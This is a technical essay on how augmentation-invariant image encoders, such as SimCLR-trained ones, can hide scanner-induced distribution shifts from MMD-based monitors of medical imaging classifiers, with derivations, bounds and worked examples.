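# Augmentation invariance in pretrained image encoders and the distribution shifts it can hide

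## How do embeddings reveal a shift, and why might they hide one?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers validated a machine-learning model and the data the model receives later. In medical imaging, it can arise when a hospital buys new equipment, a clinic begins to serve different patients, or a disease becomes more common. To detect it, a monitoring program can use an image encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The program compares the embeddings of recent images with those of a trusted reference set and raises an alarm if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. However, many encoders are trained to produce nearly identical embeddings for an image before and after a change of colour, framing or sharpness, a property called invariance. Invariance helps with recognising objects, but a new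 scanner or camera setting can alter images in much the same ways, so the embeddings may hide the resulting shift.

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The developers tested it on images from the hospital's old scanner. The hospital then installs another manufacturer's scanner, which produces images with higher contrast and slightly softer edges. The classifier, called the task model in monitoring, still returns a probability for every patient, but it gives no error message if those probabilities become less reliable.

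### Testing without diagnoses

The direct check would compare the classifier's answers with confirmed diagnoses before and after the replacement, but those diagnoses are mostly missing. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that data after deployment arrive without ground-truth annotations, which makes performance difficult or impossible to assess. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe such labels as often delayed, costly or unavailable. They also cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Shift detection instead uses the images and the classifier's outputs, which are available at once.

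Shift detection examines groups of images, unlike outlier detection, which examines images one at a time. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, describe a model that developers validate on a mixed population but hospitals then use mainly on one part of it, such as patients at sites with poorer imaging. Each new image resembles something in the validation data, so none looks unusual by itself, even though the mix of images has changed. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, note that an outlier casts doubt on one prediction, while drift calls for action on the model, such as retraining or withdrawing it.

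### Acquisition, subpopulation and prevalence shift

Terms for these changes vary between papers. Castro and colleagues classify the changes by cause. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the label (pneumonia or not) and $Z$ the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly and the image measures imperfectly.

In an acquisition shift, such as the one caused by the hospital's new scanner, $P(X \mid Z)$ changes, so the same chest would now produce a different image. *RadEdit* (2023), a paper on stress-testing medical image models, lists resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings among the things a different scanner or imaging protocol can alter.

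In a population shift, $P(Z)$ changes, for example because the hospital starts to admit older patients. Many papers call this a subpopulation or subgroup shift when the reference data already contain all the groups and only their proportions change. In a prevalence shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed, as when a bad winter brings more pneumonia but the disease looks the same on X-rays as before.

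Definitions of prevalence shift conflict. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines it with $P(Y \mid X)$ held constant, whereas Castro and colleagues and Dolin and colleagues hold $P(X \mid Y)$ constant. The second definition fits the winter example better. When pneumonia becomes more common but its appearance does not change, an ambiguous shadow on an X-ray is more likely to mean pneumonia, so by Bayes' rule $P(Y \mid X)$ generally changes. Roschewitz and colleagues also group acquisition and subpopulation shifts as "covariate shift", a change in $P(X)$ with $P(Y \mid X)$ fixed.

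All of these can change the distribution of images, and they can occur together. For example, images from a new scanner in the emergency department may differ both because the scanner is new and because the patients are sicker. A test that detects a shift in the images therefore does not identify its cause.

### From images to an alarm

In statistics, detecting a shift is a two-sample testing problem. The null hypothesis is that the reference images and the new images come from the same distribution, and the test rejects it if the observed difference would be implausibly large if they did. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, laid out a general procedure for images, and Roschewitz and colleagues adapted it to medical data.

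The hospital first chooses a fixed reference set that represents the data used to validate the classifier. For chest X-rays, Roschewitz and colleagues drew 2,000 reference images and between 100 and 1,000 new ones for each test. One of their datasets, PadChest, contains images from two scanners, so they could simulate a scanner change by altering the share of images from each.

A pretrained encoder then converts every image into an embedding. An X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels or more, and a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reduces it to 2,048 numbers. Testing these numbers instead of raw pixels helps because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, kernel-based tests like those described below lose power as the number of dimensions grows.

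Many pipelines shorten the embedding further with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most and keeps only the first few. Roschewitz and colleagues keep 32. This step can itself hide a shift. If the analyst fits the components to images from the old scanner, and the new scanner moves embeddings along a direction in which the old ones hardly varied, PCA may discard that direction before the test begins.

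The comparison itself usually relies on the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed as a test statistic. The idea is to look for a smooth function whose average differs as much as possible between the two samples; the MMD is the size of that largest difference. For a suitable class of functions nobody has to carry out the search, because the answer depends only on similarities between pairs of points. With reference embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_m$, new embeddings $h'_1, \dots, h'_n$ and a similarity function $\kappa$, called a kernel, the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

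$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa(h_i,h_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa(h'_i,h'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\kappa(h_i,h'_j).$$

The first term is the average similarity between two old-scanner images, the second is the average between two new-scanner images, and the third subtracts twice the average between an old-scanner image and a new-scanner image. With made-up averages of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55, the estimate is 0.62 + 0.60 − 1.10 = 0.12. If the choice of scanner had no effect on the embeddings, the three averages would be about equal and the estimate would be near zero, sometimes slightly negative.

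The usual kernel is the radial basis function, or RBF:

$$\kappa(h,\tilde h)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h-\tilde h\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The kernel equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones, with the bandwidth $\sigma$ setting what counts as distant. Gretton and colleagues explain that the empirical MMD vanishes when $\sigma$ is zero, because each point then resembles only itself, and when $\sigma$ is very large, because all points then look alike. As a compromise, they set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which they call a heuristic. Rabanser and colleagues, and Roschewitz and colleagues after them, write the kernel with $\sigma$ where the formula above has $\sigma^2$, so in their versions the scale of the embedding affects the result.

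An MMD of 0.12 means little until one knows how large a value chance alone would produce. A permutation test answers this by shuffling. If the null hypothesis holds, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and any reassignment of them was as likely as the real one. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) sets out why this controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size: the original statistic and the shuffled ones are exchangeable, so the original has no special tendency to be among the largest. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, give a concrete version for chest X-rays, with a fast approximation of the MMD. They take 200 reference and 200 new images, pool them, and reassign the 400 at random to two groups of 200, 999 times over. If $b$ of the shuffled statistics equal or exceed the original, then

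$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+999}.$$

The smallest possible value is 0.001. With $b = 14$ the result is 0.015, so a hospital that tolerates false alarms in 5% of tests would raise an alarm.

Related images have to be shuffled together. A mammography exam, for example, contains four images of one patient, which resemble each other regardless of the scanner. Splitting up exams can inflate the false-alarm rate, so Roschewitz and colleagues shuffle whole exams.

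The hospital chooses the false-alarm rate. Detection power, the probability of an alarm when a given shift is present, depends on the number of images, the size of the shift and the encoder. An alarm doesn't establish whether the classifier has become worse, because embeddings can move in directions that have no effect on a classifier's predictions, as Badea and colleagues note.

### Outputs and domain classifiers

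Two other tests can replace this one or be used alongside it. The output-based test compares the classifier's predictions instead of the encoder's embeddings. Rabanser and colleagues collect the predicted probabilities on both sets and run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To account for running several tests, they apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises an alarm only if a p-value is below $\alpha/K$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated false-alarm rate and $K$ is the number of classes.

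This test suits prevalence shift, because more pneumonia should produce more high probabilities. But a scanner change can push the probabilities in the same direction, and Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the two causes can be hard to distinguish using the model's outputs. If a new scanner raises the probabilities for some healthy patients and lowers them for some sick ones, the changes can also cancel out, so the overall distribution may hardly move.

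A domain classifier is a network that learns to tell the two sets apart. The analyst splits both sets in half, trains the network on the first halves to label images as "reference" or "new", and measures its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers from each set, accuracy should be about 50% if nothing has changed, and a binomial test checks whether it is higher. Roschewitz and colleagues regard the method as impractical for continuous monitoring because every new batch of images requires retraining. But a network trained from scratch on the pixels learns its features from the images being compared, so it need not inherit the invariances of a pretrained encoder.

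### What contrastive training rewards

Those invariances come from how encoders are trained without labels. In contrastive training, the network learns to recognise two altered versions of one image as a pair. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the standard example.

Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images and applies random changes, called augmentations, twice to each, which gives $2N$ "views". The encoder $f$ maps each view to an embedding $h$. A small additional network, the projection head $g$, maps $h$ to a shorter vector $z = g(h)$; in SimCLR's default setting the head has one hidden layer and reduces 2,048 numbers to 128. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

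$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1,\,k\neq i}^{2N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss weighs differences in similarity. The field generally knows this loss as InfoNCE; Chen and colleagues call their version NT-Xent. Training lowers it by making the two views of one image similar and the views of different images dissimilar. The second half of that is essential. Without it, an encoder could satisfy the demand for agreement by giving every image the same embedding, a failure that Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, describe as representation collapse.

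Suppose the augmentations make one view dark and the other bright. If $z$ recorded brightness, the two vectors would be less similar and the loss would rise. Brightness would not help to identify the matching view either, because after the random change it no longer indicates which image a view came from. Training therefore favours a $z$ that omits brightness and any other property that the augmentations vary at random.

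SimCLR's default list of augmentations has become a common template. The table gives each operation's settings at full strength and the changes in a chest X-ray that the operation resembles.

| Operation | Range | Share of views | Similar change in an X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop, resized to 224 × 224 pixels | 8–100% of the area; aspect ratio 3:4 to 4:3 | all | positioning, magnification |
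| Horizontal flip | left to right | 50% | mirrored image |
| Colour jitter | brightness shifted by up to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1; contrast and saturation multiplied by 0.2 to 1.8; hue shifted by up to a fifth of the colour circle | 80% | exposure, contrast |
| Greyscale | all colour removed | 20% | none, since X-rays are already grey |
| Gaussian blur | standard deviation 0.1 to 2.0 | 50% | sharpness, resolution |

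Chen and colleagues chose the strong colour jitter because they reasoned that crops of one photograph have similar distributions of pixel intensities, so a network could match them by comparing histograms and learn little about the objects. Jitter removes that shortcut. But a change in the intensity histogram is also one of the more obvious signs of a new scanner, which a monitor of X-ray equipment would need to detect.

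An encoder trained with augmentations may still reveal a shift in its embeddings, for two reasons. First, the loss acts on $z$, but engineers usually discard the projection head after training and use $h$, which may retain information that $z$ lacks. Second, both views of an X-ray come from the same scanner, so they share any trace of the equipment that survives cropping, jitter and blur, such as a characteristic noise pattern or a printed marker. Images made elsewhere lack that trace, so an encoder that keeps it can lower the loss.

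### Reconstruction and captions

Contrastive methods belong to a wider family that trains encoders to give similar outputs for different views of an image. DINO and its successor DINOv2, also in this family, train one network to match the output of a second, "teacher" network on another view of the same image. Two other families constrain the embedding differently.

A masked autoencoder divides an image into small patches, hides a large share of them (75%, for instance) and passes only the visible ones to the encoder. A second network, the predictor, is trained to reproduce the pixels of the hidden patches from the encoder's output, and the loss is the mean squared error between predicted and real pixels. Uelwer and colleagues explain that the hidden share must be high because neighbouring pixels are so alike that the network could otherwise score well by copying them. Training does not require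 two altered versions of an image to have similar embeddings, and a predictor without information about the brightness or contrast of the visible patches will get the hidden pixels wrong. The loss does little to make the encoder keep random noise, however, because the noise in a visible patch does not help to predict the noise in a hidden one.

In image-text training, the method behind CLIP and SigLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder learn together from large collections of captioned images. CLIP's loss has the same form as the contrastive loss above, except that an image's partner is its own caption and the competitors are the other captions in the batch; SigLIP scores each image-caption pair separately. Here the pressure towards invariance comes mainly from what captions leave out. A radiology report may mention "opacity in the right lower lobe" but not the scanner's manufacturer, in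 which case the manufacturer helps match the image to the report only to the extent that it correlates with something in the text. When captions do mention a photographic property, as in "black and white photo", the loss rewards the encoder for representing it.

### A shift that leaves the embeddings alone

With an RBF kernel, the true MMD between two distributions is zero only when the distributions are identical. In the hospital's pipeline, that guarantee covers the embeddings but not the images behind them. A mapping from many dimensions to few sends different inputs to the same output, and Rabanser and colleagues observed that one can easily construct a shift in the images that leaves the distribution of representations unchanged. They speculated that without an adversary such shifts "may be exceedingly unlikely".

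That is reasonable when the information a mapping discards is unrelated to how equipment changes. It is less safe for augmentation-trained encoders, because their designers chose which properties to discard, and scanners and protocols tend to alter the same ones: brightness, contrast, sharpness and framing. If an encoder were exactly invariant to a new scanner's effect, the embeddings would not change at all, and the monitor would raise alarms only at its false-alarm rate. Yet Roschewitz and colleagues recommend self-supervised encoders for monitoring, and trained most of theirs with SimCLR. They argue that training without labels yields a fine-grained summary of everything in the image, whereas the task model's own features are more specific to its task.

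Both arguments start from the same training procedure but lead to different predictions for the hospital with the new scanner. If the encoder has learned to discard contrast and sharpness, a monitor that receives only its embeddings may be unable to detect the scanner change. The pneumonia classifier is a separate network trained in another way, so it may still respond to those properties.

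## When does an invariant encoder make a shift undetectable?

If an encoder is exactly invariant to a change, no test on its embeddings can detect that change, no matter how many images the test uses. Most real encoders reduce the effect of a change without removing it. The chance of detecting the change then depends on the number of images and on how far the embeddings move relative to their ordinary variation.

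### Exact invariance

Let $f$ be the encoder and $t$ the effect of the hospital's new scanner, so a chest that would have produced the image $x$ on the old scanner produces $t(x)$ on the new one. Suppose that $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for every image $x$ and that the mix of patients stays the same. Each new patient's embedding is then the same as it would have been with the old scanner, so the reference and new embeddings are independent draws from a single distribution. The null hypothesis is therefore true for the embeddings, even though it is false for the images.

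A test on embeddings takes two lists of vectors and either raises an alarm or does not. Replacing the scanner does not change the distribution of those lists, so it cannot change the probability of an alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has 5% power to detect the replacement, whether it uses 100 images or a million. This holds for any test on the embeddings, including one based on the MMD or on a domain classifier trained on them.

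Ordinary preprocessing can produce exact invariance. Suppose the monitoring software subtracts each X-ray's mean intensity and divides by its standard deviation before encoding it. If a new scanner multiplies every pixel value by 1.3 and adds 10, every embedding stays the same, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of its range. A pneumonia classifier without that preprocessing step may give different answers on the new images, but a classifier that uses the same embeddings cannot.

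A kernel is "characteristic" if its MMD is zero only for identical distributions, as is true of the RBF kernel. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that an RBF kernel on a network's outputs is characteristic for the images only if the network is injective, meaning that no two images share an output. An invariant encoder is not injective, because it is designed to give an image and its augmented versions the same output.

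### Embeddings that move a little

Now suppose the new scanner does move the embeddings, but never by more than a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\lVert f(t(x)) - f(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x.$$

With an RBF kernel of bandwidth $\sigma$, the MMD between the old and new embeddings is then at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$.

To see why, note that a kernel is an inner product in another, usually much larger, space. A feature map $\psi$ sends each embedding to a point in that space, with $\kappa(h,\tilde h)=\langle\psi(h),\psi(\tilde h)\rangle$, and the MMD is the distance between the average positions of the two distributions there. The RBF kernel of an embedding with itself is 1, so

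$$\lVert\psi(h)-\psi(\tilde h)\rVert^2 = 2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h-\tilde h\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\le\frac{\lVert h-\tilde h\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The inequality holds because $1-e^{-u}\le u$. A movement of $\varepsilon$ between embeddings thus becomes a movement of at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$ in the kernel's space. The distance between two averages cannot exceed the average distance between paired points, which gives

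$$\mathrm{MMD}=\big\lVert\mathbb E\,\psi(f(X))-\mathbb E\,\psi(f(t(X)))\big\rVert\le\mathbb E\,\big\lVert\psi(f(X))-\psi(f(t(X)))\big\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

The constant depends on how one writes the kernel. With the form $\exp(-\lVert h-\tilde h\rVert^2/\gamma^2)$, which some papers use, the bound becomes $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon/\gamma$.

The median heuristic sets $\sigma$ to the typical distance between two embeddings, so $\varepsilon/\sigma$ is the scanner's effect as a fraction of the ordinary difference between two patients. If that fraction is 2%, the squared MMD is at most 0.0004. Embeddings would have to move by at least 35% of $\sigma$ on average to produce a squared MMD of 0.12, the made-up value in the earlier example.

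Whether 0.0004 is detectable depends on the noise in the estimate. Liu and colleagues give the standard result that, with $n$ images per side and no shift, $n$ times the estimated squared MMD converges to a fixed distribution as $n$ grows. The alarm threshold therefore falls in proportion to $1/n$, while the signal stays below $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$. The test has little power until $n$ is on the order of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, so an encoder that halves the movement roughly quadruples the number of images the hospital needs.

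This limits the MMD at a given bandwidth, but other tests on the same embeddings may be much better at detecting the shift. A shift that moves the embeddings very little compared with the differences between patients can still be easy to detect if it always moves them in the same direction and they otherwise hardly vary in that direction.

### Information a classifier can decode and a monitor cannot detect

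In a made-up embedding of 32 numbers, 31 describe content, such as anatomy, and vary independently between patients with variance 1. The last describes style, say image contrast, and the encoder has multiplied it by $\varepsilon$, so its standard deviation is $\varepsilon$ instead of 1. The new scanner raises contrast by one standard deviation, which moves the mean of the last number from 0 to $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means the encoder is closer to invariant.

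The calculation is simplest with the linear kernel $\kappa(h,\tilde h)=h^\top\tilde h$, for which the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two means, here $\varepsilon^2$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the embedding. When nothing has changed, the estimate from $n$ images per side has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}/n$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is the sum of the squared variances, $31+\varepsilon^4$. If the estimate is roughly normal, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when it exceeds 1.645 of these standard deviations. Power reaches 50% when that threshold equals $\varepsilon^2$:

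$$n\approx\frac{1.645\sqrt{8\,(31+\varepsilon^4)}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The table gives the number of images per side needed for 50% power under three treatments of the embedding, and the accuracy of the best possible linear classifier at telling the scanners apart.

| Scale $\varepsilon$ | Raw coordinates | Each coordinate standardised | Top 16 principal components | Ideal linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
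| 1 | 26 | 26 | varies, as all directions tie | 69% |
| 0.1 | 2,600 | 26 | no number suffices | 69% |
| 0.01 | 260,000 | 26 | no number suffices | 69% |

The raw figures are slightly too low. *A High-dimensional Convergence Theorem for U-statistics with Applications to Kernel-based Testing* (2023) points out that the linear-kernel estimate follows a shifted and rescaled chi-square distribution in the limit, not a normal one. Using the chi-square distribution raises the figures to about 30, 2,900 and 293,000.

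The classifier's accuracy does not depend on $\varepsilon$ because the classifier can undo the scaling. It gives the content coordinates no weight and places its threshold at $\varepsilon/2$, halfway between the two means of the style coordinate. Each mean is half a standard deviation from the threshold, so the classifier is right for 69% of images. If the encoder has multiplied the style coordinate by 0.01, the classifier can multiply it by 100. The linear MMD has no adjustable weights, so the variation in the 31 content coordinates hides the change in the style coordinate.

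Much of the evidence on encoders comes from linear probes. A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the embedding, but not that an MMD test would detect a change in that property with the few hundred images a hospital might collect. It is safer to infer from a failed probe that the test would miss the change, but a probe can also fail because a penalty on large weights or a lack of training examples prevents it from using a faint coordinate.

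If the hospital already had the ideal classifier, about 20 images in total would give it a 50% chance of an alarm. But learning the classifier's weights requires images from both scanners, which the hospital cannot have before the new one arrives.

An RBF kernel does not avoid the problem. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) proved in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs for Kernel and Distance based High Dimensional Two* that in high dimensions, under fairly general conditions, the RBF-kernel MMD has asymptotically the same power against a difference in means as tests specialised for detecting one, including a test equivalent to the linear-kernel MMD. Increasing the bandwidth beyond the median heuristic's choice does not change this power. In the 32-number example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the median distance is about 7.8, so by the bound from the previous section the squared MMD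 is at most 0.00016. Its true value is about 0.0001.

### Standardising, whitening and discarding

Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the reference set. In the example, this restores the case $\varepsilon=1$ whatever the encoder did, and 26 images are again enough.

That works because the style information has a coordinate to itself. Nothing in particular makes a network arrange its outputs this way. If the encoder rotates the 32 numbers so that each mixes style with the other information, every coordinate already has a variance close to 1, and dividing by it changes almost nothing. The analyst would then have to whiten the embedding by rescaling it along every direction with the inverse of the full covariance matrix, as Hotelling's classical test does. But Ramdas and colleagues recall that the test's power falls towards the false-alarm rate as the number of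 dimensions approaches the number of images, and the inverse of the sample covariance doesn't exist when there are more dimensions than images. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 dimensions, so a batch of 200 images is far too small, and the hospital would have to estimate the covariance from a much larger reference set.

Standardising also amplifies coordinates that contain only noise. Suppose the embedding had 1,000 more coordinates that barely varied and held no information about the scanner. Before standardising, they would hardly affect the test, but afterwards each would add as much noise as a content coordinate, and the test would need about 150 images per side instead of 26.

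Principal component analysis has the opposite effect. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1, the style coordinate has the smallest variance of the 32, so an analyst who fits the components to a large reference set and drops even one of them removes the only coordinate that changed. The remaining coordinates have identical distributions on both scanners, so no test on them can detect the shift. Fitting the components to old and new images together helps little, because the shift raises the variance of the style coordinate only from $\varepsilon^2$ to $1.25\,\varepsilon^2$.

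Whitening can be applied in a more general form to the MMD itself. *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Li, 2022) proved that other tests can detect smaller differences than the ordinary MMD test with the same number of samples. The MMD compares average positions in the kernel's space but ignores the covariance there. The paper's alternative takes the covariance into account, uses regularisation to limit how much it magnifies the directions with the least variance, and achieves the best possible rate. However, the test has to set aside part of the data to estimate the covariance, as *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) explains. No such refinement helps if the encoder is exactly invariant to the shift, because the embeddings then contain no difference to magnify.

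### The theorem on content and style

So far $\varepsilon$ has been a free parameter. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) establishes, for an idealised case, whether training pushes $\varepsilon$ towards zero for a given change.

In their model, a fixed rendering function $r$ produces each image, $x=r(c,s)$, from two blocks of hidden variables, content $c$ and style $s$. Augmentation produces a second image, $\tilde x=r(c,\tilde s)$, with exactly the same content but new values for a random subset of the style variables. Content may influence style, as when the sickest patients have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine.

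The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The rendering function is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an image determines its content and style uniquely.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and their density is smooth and positive almost everywhere.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and its new value can fall anywhere within some neighbourhood of the old one.

Let $F$ be the whole network, including any projection head. It has as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

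$$\mathcal L(F)=\mathbb E\,\lVert F(x)-F(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H(F(x)).$$

The first term penalises disagreement between the two versions of an image. $H$ is the differential entropy, which is largest when the outputs spread evenly over all their possible values, so the second term penalises collapse. Under these assumptions, any smooth $F$ that reaches the minimum has the form $F(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The output therefore preserves all the information about the content, with no information about the style beyond what the content implies.

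The proof first shows that a network can satisfy both terms perfectly. One can always build a function that maps the content to evenly spread outputs, and because augmentation leaves the content unchanged, this function gives both versions of an image the same output. Every other minimiser must therefore do equally well on both terms. Suppose a minimiser depended on some style variable at even one point. Because the function is smooth, it would depend on that variable throughout a small region around the point. By the third assumption, the augmentation has a positive probability of moving the variable within that region, so the two versions would sometimes get different outputs, which contradicts perfect agreement. Hence $F$ depends on the content alone. A smooth function that maps the content to evenly spread outputs must also be invertible, so $F$ loses no content.

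The link to real training is that the contrastive loss of SimCLR approximates this objective as the number of competing images grows.

In the hospital example, the theorem describes one way the exact case can arise. If the new scanner changes only style variables, then $F(t(x))=F(x)$, and a monitor that uses $F$ detects the change no more often than it raises false alarms. The invariance can also cover larger changes than any single augmentation makes. Small changes in contrast are enough if the training images together cover the whole range of contrasts, because an encoder that gives the same output for neighbouring contrasts then gives the same output across the range.

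### Why real encoders may differ

The theorem does not cover style values absent from both the training images and the augmentations. SimCLR blurs images with a standard deviation of at most 2 pixels. If a scanner produces blurrier images than any the network was trained on, the theorem does not constrain their embeddings, which may stay the same or change a lot.

A property that the augmentations never change, such as a marker printed in the corner of an image, counts as content under this definition, and under the theorem the network should preserve it. The choice of augmentations therefore determines what is content and what is style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that this is particularly important in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging.

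Real augmentations also fit the model poorly. A crop that keeps 8% of a chest X-ray may remove most of both lungs, so the two views do not share all their content. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) argue that augmentations change every hidden variable to some degree. In their account, cropping changes some variables drastically and blur changes sharpness moderately, while the object's class stays intact. They replace the two blocks with a separate setting for each variable that controls how tightly the augmented value clusters around the original.

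The resulting loss of information can be almost total. When Rusak and colleagues trained a small network on synthetic data with ten hidden variables, in two groups of five, training with the standard loss preserved essentially nothing about the group that varied more ($R^2$ of about 0, where 1 means perfect recovery). In another experiment, on generated images of handwritten digits, they gave all ten variables different degrees of variation, and a linear readout scored about 77%. They also devised a loss function that learns how strongly to weigh each variable, which raised the score above 99%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the new loss function retained more information about the augmentations, but accuracy at recognising objects fell from 68.2% to 59.0%, so developers who choose encoders by their recognition accuracy have little reason to adopt it.

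Training can also discard content that, according to the theorem, the encoder should keep. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of object under varying colours, positions and lighting, then trained encoders with different augmentations. Colour distortion removed most information about hue, as predicted. But when small crops were the only augmentation, a classifier using the encoder's output could identify the object in just 14% of images, no better than guessing, even though cropping does not change what kind of object is shown. The background's hue could be recovered almost perfectly. Background colour was apparently enough to match the two views, and the network had learned little else. A monitor could therefore miss shifts in properties that no augmentation was meant to alter.

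The theorem also does not guarantee that a network of the usual size discards style. It requires exactly as many outputs as there are content variables. SimCLR's projection head has 128 outputs, and nobody knows how many content variables chest X-rays have. In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that a network with too many outputs used the extra ones to encode style, because doing so raises the entropy.

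When style depends on content, a probe can predict much of the style from an embedding that encodes only content. In these simulations, the output explained about 7% of the variation in style when the two were independent and 80% when content influenced style, although the network still isolated the content almost perfectly. In a hospital, a probe might identify the portable machine from an embedding only because that machine's patients are sicker. Replacing the machine without changing the patients would then leave the embeddings unchanged, and a monitor would miss a change in equipment that the probe seemed able to identify.

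The most important gap for monitoring is that the theorem applies to the projection head's output $z=g(f(x))$, not to the embedding $h=f(x)$ that most pipelines use. Information about contrast can remain in $h$ and be removed by the head, so perfect invariance of $z$ does not imply that $h$ is invariant. Rusak and colleagues recovered more information about augmentations before the head than after it.

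Some monitors do use the final output, however. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) applied an MMD test with an RBF kernel to the 128 outputs of SimCLR's projection head. The goal was to detect changes in which kinds of object appear in ImageNet photographs, and an output that isolates content suits that purpose. The same detector would be riskier to use for detecting a new camera.

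### Adding the pixels back to the kernel

A monitor can escape exact invariance by comparing pixels as well as embeddings. Liu and colleagues proposed a kernel that does both:

$$k(x,\tilde x)=\big[(1-w)\,\kappa\big(\phi(x),\phi(\tilde x)\big)+w\big]\,q(x,\tilde x).$$

Here $\phi$ is a deep network that extracts features, $\kappa$ is an RBF kernel on those features, $q$ is an RBF kernel on the raw images and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If two images have the same features but different pixels, the bracket equals 1 and the kernel reduces to $q(x,\tilde x)$, which is less than 1, so the images no longer count as identical.

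Liu and colleagues proved that this kernel is characteristic for any positive $w$, whatever the network. The reason is short. The squared MMD is linear in the kernel, so it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{MMD}_k^2=(1-w)\,\mathrm{MMD}_{\kappa q}^2+w\,\mathrm{MMD}_q^2\ \ge\ w\,\mathrm{MMD}_q^2.$$

Neither part can be negative, and the pixel kernel's part is positive whenever the two image distributions differ. With enough images, the test will therefore detect any shift, including one to which the network is exactly invariant.

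The number of images needed to detect a shift may be very large. The guaranteed part of the signal is only $w$ times the pixel kernel's signal, which is often weak, so with $w=0.01$ it is 1% of that. Even a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 dimensions. If these all varied independently with variance 1 and a shift moved the mean by one standard deviation along a single direction, the earlier formula for the linear kernel would give about 1,040 images per side, compared with 26 in 32 dimensions. This is only a rough guide because real pixels are correlated. A change in overall brightness could be far easier to detect because it adds up over the whole image.

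Changes in sharpness or noise are less favourable, since they can alter only how much the pixels vary and leave the average image almost the same. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) analyses a related case where two distributions differ only in the variance of one coordinate among many. With the median bandwidth, the squared MMD is smaller than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, by a factor that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. As coordinates are added, the squared MMD therefore shrinks even though the divergence stays the same.

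Liu and colleagues obtained good power with moderate numbers of images. They compared CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs, with CIFAR-10.1, a later test set meant to match it. With 1,000 images from each for training and 1,031 for testing, their kernel detected a difference in 74% of runs, against 32% for an RBF kernel on the pixels with an optimised bandwidth. With 400 real and 400 artificial handwritten digits, their kernel detected a difference in 99.6% of runs, against 36% for the RBF kernel.

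Those results come from features that Liu and colleagues trained to separate the two datasets being tested. This requires some of the new images for training and different ones for the test. They caution that features borrowed from another task work only if they capture the difference between the datasets, which is hard to know in advance. A frozen encoder that is invariant to the new scanner does not capture that difference, so any alarm would have to come from the pixel kernel and would need as many images as that kernel requires.

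## Does training on augmented images erase colour, crop and blur?

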